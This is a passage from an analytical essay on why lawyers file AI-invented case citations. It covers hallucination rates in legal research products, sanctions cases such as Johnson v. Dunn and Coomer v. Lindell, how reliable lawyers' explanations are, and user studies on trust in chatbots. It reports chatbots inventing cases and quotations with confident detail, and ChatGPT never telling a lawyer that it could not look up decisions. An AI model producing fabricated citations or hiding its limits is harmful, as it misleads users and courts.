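The usual source for error rates is *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025, that tested commercial legal research products built on retrieval. Demir reports that the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Cheong and colleagues give nearly the same range for the AI tools of Lexis and Westlaw, with 34% at the top, and 43% for GPT-4.

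These rates measure how often the products gave answers that Taranukhin and Shwartz describe as "incorrect or misgrounded", not how often they invented a case. An incorrect answer gets the law wrong. A misgrounded one, like the 30-day rule above, cites a source that does not support it. A lawyer could therefore be right that these products seldom invent cases and still receive a faulty answer to at least one question in six.

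The chance of getting at least one faulty answer grows with each question a lawyer asks. If each answer independently had a 17% chance of being faulty, a lawyer who asked five questions would get at least one faulty answer about six times in ten. At 33%, this would happen nearly nine times in ten. Researchers' test questions may be harder than the ones lawyers usually ask, so the rates in practice could be lower.

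The comparison with GPT-4 supports the companies' claim that retrieval helps. The best product made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4, but the worst made only about a fifth fewer, a small gain for a tool that a lawyer might trust completely. Demir also cites a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, but that figure comes from a different study, and comparing it with the products' 17% would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

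All of these figures describe old software. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, and the underlying models and search methods have changed since Magesh and colleagues ran their tests, so current products may well do better. UNC Law Library was still citing the 17% to 33% range in June 2026, with *Farris* as an example of the problem. *Farris* shows that a product Howe's office acquired in August 2025 could produce false quotations, but one brief cannot show how often this happens. Demir's experiment in October 2026 and the citation-checking tests by Liu and colleagues used general models, so neither measured current Westlaw or Lexis products.

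### What the companies promise and what they warn about

Companies have marketed some of the products in the Magesh study as hallucination-free, according to Demir. A buyer who believed that would have no reason to check whether a case exists or whether the tool reports its holding correctly.

Some advice implies less directly that legal products are safe, by placing the danger in consumer tools. Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* includes the Morgan & Morgan sanctions in *Wadsworth* among its examples, but Ayala used a platform that his own firm had launched for its lawyers, not a consumer product. Thomson Reuters is right that consumer chatbots carry special risks, including for confidential material. Still, a reader could easily take *Wadsworth* as a reason to trust any tool that a firm has approved, even though Ayala's firm had approved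 the one he used.

The companies can fairly reply that retrieval lowers the error rate and that they tell users to verify. Lexis had warned the Washington lawyer, who admitted ignoring the warning. Morgan made a similar argument for MX2.law, which he said was meant "to help a lawyer perform, not to replace the lawyer's performance". No publisher could sensibly promise that a lawyer will never need to read the cases. Lawyers had to read them before AI existed, because an ordinary search can also return a passage that doesn't support the point.

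But an instruction to verify does not specify how to do it. After *Wadsworth*, Morgan & Morgan added a box that users must click before each session to acknowledge that they "must independently verify" whatever the AI generates. The Louisiana lawyer could have clicked it in good conscience, since she said she had verified her citations in a Westlaw product. Ayala might have thought the firm's platform had already verified his.

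A more useful instruction would be to open each opinion outside the AI feature, compare its name with the citation and search it for every quoted phrase. The lawyer would then read enough to see what the court decided and why, and check whether a later court has overruled the decision. These steps take much longer than clicking a link and use up some of the time the product was supposed to save, so a company that advertises the time saved has some reason to keep the instruction vague.

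## Lawyers who knew the risk and did not check

Some lawyers filed invented cases after their own firms had warned them that language models invent cases. Mistaken beliefs about the software do not explain this well, since the warning should have corrected them. Deadlines, habit and trust in colleagues may explain more.

### Five citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, filed two motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The motions contained five false citations, and Johnson's lawyers suspected that AI had generated them.

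Matthew Reeves, a partner, had added all five. According to *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, he had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and had not looked up any of the cases it gave him. He had first used ChatGPT for questions about diet, family trips and colleges for his son, and later used it at work to find background on witnesses and prison policies.

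In June 2023 the firm had warned all its lawyers by email that a language model's output can look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be wholly inaccurate. Anyone who wanted to use one for research needed written permission and had to check the results by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about the firm's limits on AI and had not complied. Judge Anna Manasco does not report that he admitted knowing ChatGPT could invent cases. She inferred that he knew from the warnings he had received from his firm and from federal courts. Her inference is reasonable, but he may not have remembered the 2023 email two years later.

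William Cranford drafted, signed and filed both motions. He read Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors, and said he did not typically check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the group, approved one motion about fifteen minutes after receiving it, having looked mainly at the facts and the headings. He never read the other motion. He expected whoever added a case to have checked it.

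Lunsford explained that he and Reeves usually took extra citations from the team's earlier briefs. Manasco criticised this habit, but it at least meant the cases probably existed. When Reeves used ChatGPT instead, Cranford had no way of knowing the source had changed, and he treated the new citations like the old ones. Knowing more about chatbots would not have helped him, because he did not know one was involved.

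Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, so Manasco relied on the court's inherent power. She found all three men's conduct equivalent to bad faith. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. They also had to give her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She did not sanction the firm, whose precautions she considered reasonable.

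Manasco thought a fine would be too weak. Other courts had mostly fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000, and she took the growing number of cases as proof that these fines did not deter them. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* argues for a more calibrated approach than hers. Some judges have gone further than Manasco. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers, on both sides, from a fee dispute and barred two of them from the district for two years.

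### *In re Martin* and whether the danger was well known

In the same month as the *Johnson* order, Thomas Nield, the lawyer in *In re Martin*, gave a bankruptcy judge in Chicago the opposite explanation. He said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. He also challenged a statement in the *Wadsworth* ruling that lawyers generally knew about the problem. He argued that the Wyoming judge had cited no study or survey of lawyers to support it.

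Judge Michael Slade replied that any lawyer still unaware of the danger was "living in a cloud". He pointed out that Chief Justice John Roberts had discussed invented citations in his annual report for 2023. Slade ordered Nield and his firm to pay $5,500 and required Nield to attend a training session on AI.

Slade's answer settles the legal question, because a lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry and the information was easy to find, but it doesn't show whether Nield knew of the risk. Heavy publicity makes ignorance less likely. Still, only a survey or something similar could show how many lawyers knew, so Nield's complaint about the missing evidence was fair.

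Judges have also disagreed about how much to expect lawyers to know. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026) describes a split in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. Two of three judges issued only a reprimand, partly because their court had not yet ruled on AI. The third, Jane Roth, would have gone further. She thought lawyers did not need a reminder for each new technology, since they had always had to verify what they submit.

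### How a check comes to seem unnecessary

Lawyers often explain that they were short of time. Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career, defended the Department of Defense in a suit over medication coverage, *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (E.D.N.C. 2026). He testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, and that when he noticed, three days before Christmas 2025, he "panicked" and used AI to catch up. He said he meant to check the result and "could have sworn" that he had edited it. The brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed several real cases.

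Renfer's account, like many others, is less credible because it changed under questioning. He first called the problem a clerical error and did not mention AI until the judge questioned him about each false passage. The judge found that he had acted knowingly, but imposed only a public reprimand because Renfer had already lost his job. Still, someone who says he intended to check the text is admitting he knew it needed checking.

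Other cases show similar signs of pressure. Reeves returned his changes to one of the *Johnson* motions at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. The Boston Bar Association's *ChatGPT Is Not a Lawyer* quotes an explanation that another prosecutor was "constantly in court" and "going too fast in her research and drafting". Neither fact proves that pressure caused the mistakes, because many lawyers work late and still check their citations.

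A lawyer who is sure of the law may feel that a citation is only a formality. Reeves wanted support for two ordinary points, including that vague, general objections to discovery requests do not work. The corrected motions supported the same points with real cases. Butler Snow said he was "tempted by the convenience" of AI, and later asked the court to consider that the motions had stated the law correctly. Manasco refused, writing that a lighter sanction for that reason would make unverified AI more attractive to lawyers who are "already confident in their legal conclusion".

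Habit could have a similar effect. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's citations are false and that the errors are independent. This assumed rate is within the range that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT's free models from mid-2024 to late 2025. A lawyer looks up 30 citations in a row and finds no errors. At a minute each, the checks have taken half an hour, and the next one has only a 2% chance of finding a false citation.

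But a brief with 20 citations is much more likely to contain a false one. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one false citation. Each look-up seems wasteful when considered alone, but 20 minutes of look-ups could remove most of the risk for the whole brief.

The run of 30 sound citations also says less about the error rate than it seems to:

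| Share of citations that are false | Chance that 30 in a row are sound | Chance of at least one false citation in a brief with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 18% |
| 2% | 55% | 33% |
| 5% | 21% | 64% |
| 10% | 4% | 88% |

Even if 5% of a model's citations were wrong, about one lawyer in five would get 30 correct citations in a row. Errors are also more common for obscure cases, so a lawyer can't reliably judge the model's accuracy on those from its accuracy on famous ones.

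It is unclear how far this applies to Reeves. He swore that he had never before used a chatbot to generate citations for a court filing, so he had no earlier correct citations to reassure him. A second law firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by members of the team and found no other fabrications. This supports his account, though the check could not show whether any of the correct citations had come from ChatGPT. If past use misled him, it was probably because he had received useful answers about trips and colleges, where he might never have noticed a mistake.

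A lawyer in *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, seems to have thought that a low error rate was good enough. According to the New York State Bar Association, he told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate. His papers contained 23 fake citations, many of which he filed after learning of the problem. At 90% accuracy, nearly every brief of ordinary length can be expected to contain a false citation, as the table's last row shows.

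### Leaving the check to someone else

In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a former executive of the voting machine company Dominion sued Mike Lindell, the head of the bedding company My Pillow, for defamation. A brief that Lindell's lawyers filed in February 2025 had nearly thirty defective citations, some to cases that did not exist. The lead lawyer, Christopher Kachouroff, told the judge that he had written a draft and then "ran it through AI" (Wang, 2025). He had not checked the citations himself, leaving that to his colleague, Jennifer DeMaster. He agreed that he had known Rule 11 still applied.

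DeMaster swore that before they filed, both lawyers worried about the reliability of the citations, and that Kachouroff thought some probably came from AI drafts and wanted them deleted. The day before filing, she emailed him that she had replaced a few inaccurate cases. She later sent him a "final" version that still contained three nonexistent cases, along with a Westlaw report on its citations. Finding a few false citations is a good reason to suspect the rest, but the two lawyers seem to have concluded that they had fixed the problem.

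They told Judge Nina Wang that they had filed the wrong draft by mistake. She compared the files and did not believe the explanation. The version that both lawyers had reviewed was nearly the same as the one they filed, and the supposedly correct version came with notes about changes made in late April, after her order to show cause. She fined them $3,000 each and held Kachouroff's firm liable with him for his fine. Renfer had also blamed an unfinished draft. This explanation suits a lawyer who can't claim ignorance of the risk, because it implies that a careful version existed.

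Lawyers may also delegate to people who are not lawyers. Chung (2026) writes in the Third Circuit case, *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, that the lawyer had filed legal authority which a non-attorney summarised for him. Courts treat trusting other people's work in this way as a failure in itself. In April 2026 a California judge fined Lenden Webb $1,001, mainly for not supervising a colleague who had filed invented citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

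Trusting a colleague is often sensible, since no firm could work if everyone repeated everyone else's research. But that trust fails when each person assumes the check happened at another stage. Cranford relied on Reeves because Reeves was senior, and Lunsford relied on both of them. Renfer made a similar mistake on his own when he put off the check and never did it.

### What better information should change

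These cases involve different kinds of ignorance, and each leads to a different prediction about what a warning would do.

| What the lawyer thought | Example | What better information should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots do not invent cases | Nield, by his own account | Prevent most repeats |
| Chatbots invent cases, but rarely, or so clumsily that a lawyer would notice | The lawyer in *LeTennier*, perhaps | Help only if it covers how often errors occur and how normal they look |
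| The text needs checking, but somebody else will do it, or there will be time later | Kachouroff and Renfer | Change little |

The same judge sanctioned Raja Rajan, a lawyer from Cherry Hill, New Jersey, twice, which makes his case close to a test of whether a lawyer who knows the risk will check. In the first case, he said that he had "never in [his] wildest dreams" expected AI to provide artificial cases, according to LawNext's *My Dear Miss Glory, the Robots Are Not People* (2025). In February 2025, Judge Kai Scott fined him $2,500 and ordered him to take a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics.

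A year later he filed another brief with six faulty citations, one of them to an invented case. He could no longer claim ignorance, and instead told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had been short of time and took a "shortcut", using one chatbot to write the brief and another to verify the citations. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc*, Scott (2026) records his argument that her standing order on AI had not clearly required "human verification only". She answered that he could have asked for more time, and fined him $5,000.

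Rajan apparently learned from the first sanction that citations need checking, since he had not checked them at all in 2025. But he now mistakenly believed that a second chatbot could check them. A better training course might have prevented this. It is not certain that he completed the earlier training, since Scott also ordered him to prove that he had.

Kachouroff's second sanction is harder to interpret. After the trial he filed a brief that misdescribed the holding of a Kansas trial court's decision and attributed the decision to the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court above Wang's. In March 2026 Wang wrote that her earlier sanctions seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*, 2026). Kachouroff replied that he had checked the brief and that the only generative AI he had used was Westlaw's,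 for research. Wang doubted that the error was only human, because his earlier brief had also assigned real cases to the wrong courts. She fined him $5,000, in a decision quoted in Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*.

If Kachouroff's account is true, the first sanction may have changed which tools he used but not how carefully he checked. If Wang's suspicion is right, it may not have changed his tools either. Not knowing about invented cases does not explain his conduct in either version. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation* reports that he told the journal after the first sanction that AI is useful for organisation and argument but "is not a legal research tool".

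Kathryn Curry, a California lawyer, said that two citations invented by ChatGPT got into her brief during a "teaching moment" with her daughter about the risks of AI. The judge believed her and rejected a proposed $5,000 sanction (Law360, *Atty Avoids Sanctions After Adding AI Hallucinations To Brief*, 2025).

These repeat offenders cannot show how often warnings work, because a lawyer who learns from a warning does not come back to court for the same thing. The national totals do not show this either. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026, so the problem clearly continued after the publicity about *Mata*. But lawyers' use of AI also grew, so the error rate per filing could have fallen while the total rose. A proper test would compare the error rates of lawyers with and without training,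 or at least divide the number of incidents by the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI.

Some employers have responded by requiring a specific check instead of issuing another general warning. After *Johnson*, Butler Snow said it would require someone to confirm, before filing, that every citation exists and is accurate and relevant. It also planned to tell junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it, which addresses Cranford's mistake.

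A firm's AI policy helps only if its lawyers follow it. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with invented citations. The firm already had AI policies, training requirements and a second review. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it admitted that its lawyers had not followed the policies and that the second review had also missed the false citations.

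## Whether the explanations show what lawyers believed

Most of the evidence about what these lawyers believed comes from their own statements, made after a court or an opponent found the error. Many of them probably told the truth as they remembered it. But a lawyer who knew the risk could often have written the same statement, and even a true statement shows only what one person believed, not how common the belief is.

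### What a lawyer gains from each explanation

A sincere mistake about the software doesn't excuse a failure to check, but it can help a lawyer avoid a finding of bad faith. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they were "unaware" that AI could fabricate information, or saw the tool as equivalent to a curated legal database such as Westlaw. They may have been telling the truth, but because these explanations could help them, there is good reason to look for other evidence of what they believed.

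Pleading ignorance works less well now that judges expect every lawyer to have heard of the problem. A lawyer caught in 2026 may do better to blame a deadline. Liu and colleagues cite court papers from New York, Kansas and New Mexico in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. If fewer lawyers now claim to have mistaken a chatbot for a search engine, it may be because fewer believe it or because judges no longer accept the excuse.

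The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* advises lawyers that prompt correction and transparency tend to reduce the consequences. According to the ABA Journal, a speaker at the American Bar Association's technology conference said, "Falling on your sword is the best option." This advice encourages lawyers to be honest about facts that a judge can check, such as whether they used ChatGPT. But a judge can't check what a lawyer thought ChatGPT was doing, so a lawyer who admits using it can still give a convenient answer about that.

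Someone else may also have chosen the words of a lawyer's explanation. Lawyers facing sanctions often hire counsel, who know which state of mind the court will ask about. In *Mata*, the phrase "search engine" appeared in the record only after Schwartz had hired lawyers. Language models may have written some explanations. Landymore, in *Lawyer Gets Caught Using AI in Court*, describes a New York lawyer, Michael Fourte, who at first refused to admit using AI and then reportedly used it to write his explanation to the court. A language model asked to explain fake citations will produce the usual kind of apology, whatever the lawyer had been thinking.

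Even an honest lawyer may misremember what they believed when they used the tool. By the time a judge asks, the lawyer knows that the cases are fake and has probably read about hallucinations. Many lawyers may never have wondered where the citations came from, since people seldom ask how a tool works while it seems to be working. When asked, these lawyers can easily answer that they thought it was a search engine, and they may sincerely remember having thought so.

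Statements that hurt the speaker are more credible. The lawyer in *LeTennier* who told judges that 90% of his citations were accurate probably meant it, because the statement made him look worse and no sensible adviser would have suggested it.

### Lawyers who never reach a hearing

Courts hear explanations only from people whose errors somebody caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) reports a Westlaw search covering one month. State trial courts handle the overwhelming majority of American cases, but only one of the 11 opinions came from a state trial court, because those courts' opinions rarely reach Westlaw. In other cases a judge may notice a fake citation and not mention it, or nobody may notice it.

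By April 2026, the incidents in one tracker had involved 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges, according to Cheong and colleagues. A judge who cites an invented case in a ruling does not receive an order to show cause, so there is little record of what those 16 believed.

The most important missing group is the lawyers who had the same belief but checked their citations anyway. An example with made-up numbers shows why they matter. Suppose 1,200 lawyers do research with a chatbot, and everyone who skips the check files a fake case and gets caught. The courts see 60 lawyers, of whom 50 thought the chatbot was a search engine. Either of these situations would produce that record:

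| Situation | Lawyers with the belief | Of these, skipped the check | Lawyers without it | Of these, skipped the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief causes most of the errors | 200 | 50 (25%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| The belief makes no difference | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |

Correcting the belief would reduce the number of lawyers caught from 60 to 12 if it causes most of the errors, but would leave the number at 60 if it makes no difference. The judges would hear the same explanations in both cases. Only the lawyers who checked could show which case is closer to the truth, and nobody orders them to explain themselves.

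Many lawyers use AI and could be asked about it. In the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI. Of those, 63% used ChatGPT and 53% used AI for legal research, the most common purpose. In Britain, the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals*. Almost all lawyers who use these tools have therefore checked their work, been lucky or escaped notice, and the hearings can't show how many are in each group.

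### Four reviews of the sanctioned lawyers

Four reviews have each looked at many cases. All of them started from Charlotin's database, so they share its gaps and probably cover many of the same lawyers.

404 Media published the first in September 2025. Its reporters bought court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers, but few replied. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free blamed a paralegal he had hired for it. Two months later, Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* reported a similar pattern in 23 cases that ended in sanctions. The most common excuse was that the lawyer had not known anyone had used AI to draft the filing.

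A lawyer who gives this excuse says nothing about how they think a language model works. The person who typed the prompts might be able to explain what they believed, but may never give an account to the court. So the beliefs described in the earlier cases come mostly from lawyers who admitted using the software themselves, a smaller group that may not be typical.

One lawyer in the Ars Technica review said he had mistaken Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes on Google's results page, for ordinary search results. This was an unusual version of the search-engine belief, because he was using a search engine but was wrong about which part of the page the search had found. His claim is easier to believe than most such claims, because the summaries and the search results appear together.

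*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, October 2025) examined which lawyers were involved in a sample of 114 American cases with orders from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were lawyers practising alone and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. These figures don't establish that lawyers in small firms understand AI less well. Many American lawyers work in small firms, and a large firm is more likely to have a second lawyer who catches the error before filing. Small firms may also lack the subscriptions that make checking easy.

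Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool, and ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those. Pfefferkorn writes that in many cases the attorney had not understood that AI tools can be inaccurate, but she gives no count. A court order can usually report only what the attorney said about their understanding.

The fourth review is *After the Hallucination* (2026) by Adam Feldman, a legal analyst who shares a surname with the lawyer in *Flycatcher*. He examined 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers, then used a stricter sample that had enough information about how each lawyer responded. Nearly every serious error led to a serious consequence. But serious consequences were much less common for lawyers who promptly admitted the problem, and more common for those who misled the court, shifted blame or made further errors.

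This supports the advice to confess, though candour may not explain the whole difference. A lawyer with one bad citation can confess more easily than a lawyer with twenty. The same judge also chooses the penalty and decides whether the explanation was misleading, and a judge who is already angry may be quicker to decide that it was.

None of the four reviews tested whether the explanations were true, for instance by comparing them with chat histories. None of them counted how many lawyers held each belief about the software, or compared the sanctioned lawyers with others who used the same tools and filed accurate briefs.

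### Evidence that is harder to fake

The best evidence of what a lawyer believed is a chat log from before anyone objected to the filing, because the lawyer wrote the prompts to get work done and wasn't trying to persuade a judge. Schwartz's requests to "show me more cases" are an example. His later screenshots are weaker evidence because he gave conflicting accounts of when he had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real.

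Chat logs may become less reliable evidence of what lawyers believed as lawyers learn that courts read them. The law firm MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* advises saving prompts and replies, partly to defend against accusations of recklessness. A lawyer who follows this advice might add "make sure these are all real" to a prompt to look diligent later, without expecting the instruction to work.

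The next kind of evidence is behaviour that would make little sense if the lawyer knew the text was false. For example, Michael Cohen gave the invented cases to his own attorney, which persuaded Judge Furman that Cohen had believed they were real. Such behaviour is good evidence that someone trusted the text, but much weaker evidence of why. Cohen might have thought of Bard as a search engine or a knowledgeable researcher, or he might not have thought about what it was.

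Sworn testimony is weaker evidence of what a lawyer believed, because a document can rarely disprove a statement about a past belief, so a witness can lie about one with little risk of being caught. Still, the witness could be prosecuted for lying and has to answer follow-up questions, which is how Judge Castel got Schwartz to drop his claim about the meaning of "F.3d".

Apologies written after the error came to light are the weakest evidence of what lawyers believed. 404 Media quotes one from South Carolina in which the lawyer blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". The lawyer admitted to both carelessness and ignorance but did not explain what that naïve understanding was.

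Genuine evidence can also be irrelevant to what a lawyer believed. A Texas lawyer who blamed computer trouble, among other things, gave the court a $480 invoice for repairs. The invoice supports his claim that the office computers had problems, but it doesn't show what he or his law clerk thought of AI.

The table applies this ranking to the main beliefs in the earlier cases.

| Belief | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | How far it goes |
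|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is a search engine | Schwartz's first prompts | Chat log | Strong for his original research, weaker after Avianca objected |
| A chatbot can check citations | Rajan's statement that he used a second chatbot to verify them | Later explanation | Weak, because it was also his defence |
| An edit leaves citations alone | Gottlieb's account, which stayed the same for five months | Statements to the court | Moderate; his saved draft could confirm it |
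| A summary adds nothing | Aarons filed invented testimony that could have hurt his own client | Behaviour | Strong that he did not know the testimony was false, weak on why |
| A legal or in-house product is safe | Ayala's prompts, and his earlier filings with real Westlaw citations | Chat log and behaviour | Moderate, because haste would also explain them |
| Somebody else has fixed the citations | DeMaster's email to Kachouroff about replacing inaccurate cases | Message from the time | Strong that both knew of false citations, weak on what each expected the other to do |

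*N.Z. v. Fenix* (2025) gives some further support for the belief about edits. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that a California federal court found that an attorney had used ChatGPT to help draft briefs and had not realised when it was changing her text. The finding probably relies on her own account. Still, two apparently unconnected lawyers described the same surprise, although Gottlieb wrote his explanation two months later and could have read about hers.

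### The same beliefs where nobody faces punishment

The lawyers' accounts are more plausible if people with nothing at stake describe chatbots in the same way. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, inside a web browser. The students had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not this one. They thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a visit to a city, and then answered questions.

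The students most often pictured Copilot as a search engine that looked up their question on the web and summarised the results. This is close to what Schwartz and Cohen said. But the students were nearly right, because Copilot did search the web and displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". The study is good evidence that people readily form this picture when a product encourages it, but weaker evidence of how people pictured ChatGPT in early 2023, which did not search the web or show such messages.

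The students' treatment of citations matches the hearings more closely. They knew about hallucinations and said that important results needed checking, yet they generally trusted the links in Copilot's answers without opening them. One student asked about the drawbacks of thyme, looked at a source at the interviewer's suggestion, and found a site about talking to people in distress that had "thyme" in its name as part of a memory aid. The student began to wonder about the answer but still thought it was correct because it sounded logical. Schwartz reacted similarly when he could not find *Varghese* and supposed it might be unpublished.

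Seymour and colleagues saw no sign that the students' trust depended on their past dealings with the company behind the chatbot. This is slight evidence against the idea that Cohen trusted Bard because it came from Google, or that Howe trusted CoCounsel because it came with Westlaw. But the students were planning a day out, so the study is a weak test of whether a legal publisher's reputation leads lawyers to trust its chatbot.

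*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) is a conceptual paper, not a survey, so it can't show how common such beliefs are. The six misconceptions concern next-token prediction (choosing the next piece of text), blandness, copying from training data, memory of users, safety training and human-like understanding. None is exactly the belief that a chatbot searches a database, though the belief that a model only copies its training data is close. Lin also cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it.

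Lin argues that a person can hold informal and technical explanations at the same time. That would explain how Schwartz could describe ChatGPT as both a faulty search tool and a text generator in one sworn statement. Lin also counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception, because a finished product may add search and other tools to the model. A lawyer who stopped thinking of a chatbot as a search engine and began thinking of it as just autocomplete would still misunderstand one that searches the web for some questions.

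### Judging an answer by reading it

A lawyer who doesn't clearly understand the software might still notice a bad answer by reading it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Its 301 American participants saw answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each was given 40 questions, either multiple-choice or trivia, with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers chose questions that varied widely in difficulty for the models, which answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

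One measure of skill is how often a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that readers could not see in the text. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

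In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at judging these answers, but their own choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

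These results fit *Mata*, where ChatGPT gave Schwartz long summaries and quotations that added detail but no evidence. They do not depend on any particular belief about the software, and someone who knew exactly how a language model works might do just as badly. Most participants also lacked expert knowledge, and those given trivia questions could not look up the answers, whereas a lawyer can. The experiments therefore help explain why reading ChatGPT's answer was a poor way to check it, but not why a lawyer did no other checks.

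A model's stated confidence can mislead readers too. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence out of 10 (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). Of the verdicts rated 9 or higher, 4 were wrong for ChatGPT, 9 for Perplexity and 19 for Meta AI. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a Supreme Court judge, which may have made them sound more confident.

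### Lawyers who know that AI makes mistakes

Surveys suggest that few lawyers are wholly unaware that AI can produce fabricated or inaccurate output. *Scaling up*, from the publisher LexisNexis, reports a mid-2026 survey of 543 British legal professionals, of whom 94% used AI. The share concerned about such output had risen from 57% in early 2024 to 83%. A lawyer who knew nothing of the problem in 2026 would therefore be unusual, though the lawyers who face sanction hearings could well come from the minority who were not concerned.

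In the same survey, 81% felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, up from 65% in early 2024. LexisNexis sells such products, but the preference is reasonable because retrieval reduces errors. It is also consistent with the hearings, in which some lawyers seemed to have relaxed once they were using a professional tool. The survey does not show whether the lawyers who felt more comfortable also checked the AI's output less.

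Some lawyers are more sceptical. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. It also describes a test in New Jersey, where experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of the answers. Lawyers who test a tool this way before relying on it are unlikely to appear at a sanctions hearing.

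The D.C. Bar cites a 2026 industry survey in which 54% of firms had no structured AI training. About 20% of respondents called a lack of knowledge about AI a significant barrier to using it, down from 38% in 2025. Lawyers may have learned more in that year, or may only have become more confident that they know enough.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Although 81.6% knew that filing invented cases could lead to contempt of court, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Finding a fake may teach people to check, as John and colleagues suggest, but people who check more will also find more fakes, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these two effects.

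None of these results show how lawyers think a chatbot produces a citation. Researchers could survey lawyers about this and ask the same lawyers how often they look up the cases. Without both answers, it is unclear whether correcting the belief would change much.

Some experiments suggest that people defer to AI even without a specific mistaken belief. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes one in which participants classified images using guidance that was right only half the time. Among participants who thought the guidance came from AI, those with a favourable view of AI did worse than those with a less favourable view. The researchers found no such difference among participants who thought it came from humans. In a simulation of drone warfare, participants' first judgments were mostly accurate, but they changed their minds in most cases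 where a robot giving random feedback disagreed with them.

Researchers at Boston University tested whether knowing about an error is enough to make people check. They warned students that ChatGPT writes inaccurate summaries of academic sources and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematical ability, and some said they checked less because of the time limit. Lawyers may be just as selective about what they check, which would fit Aarons's trust in ChatGPT's summary of the trial.

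## Model behaviours that would correct the beliefs

A warning in a training course or a firm-wide email can arrive long before a lawyer needs it. Reeves, the partner in *Johnson v. Dunn*, received his firm's email two years before he asked ChatGPT for cases. A chatbot can include a warning in its reply, just as the lawyer is making the mistake, and can address the exact case in question. As far as the *Mata* record shows, ChatGPT never told Schwartz that it could not look up decisions, although he repeatedly asked it for them.

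### How a chatbot replies when it cannot do the task

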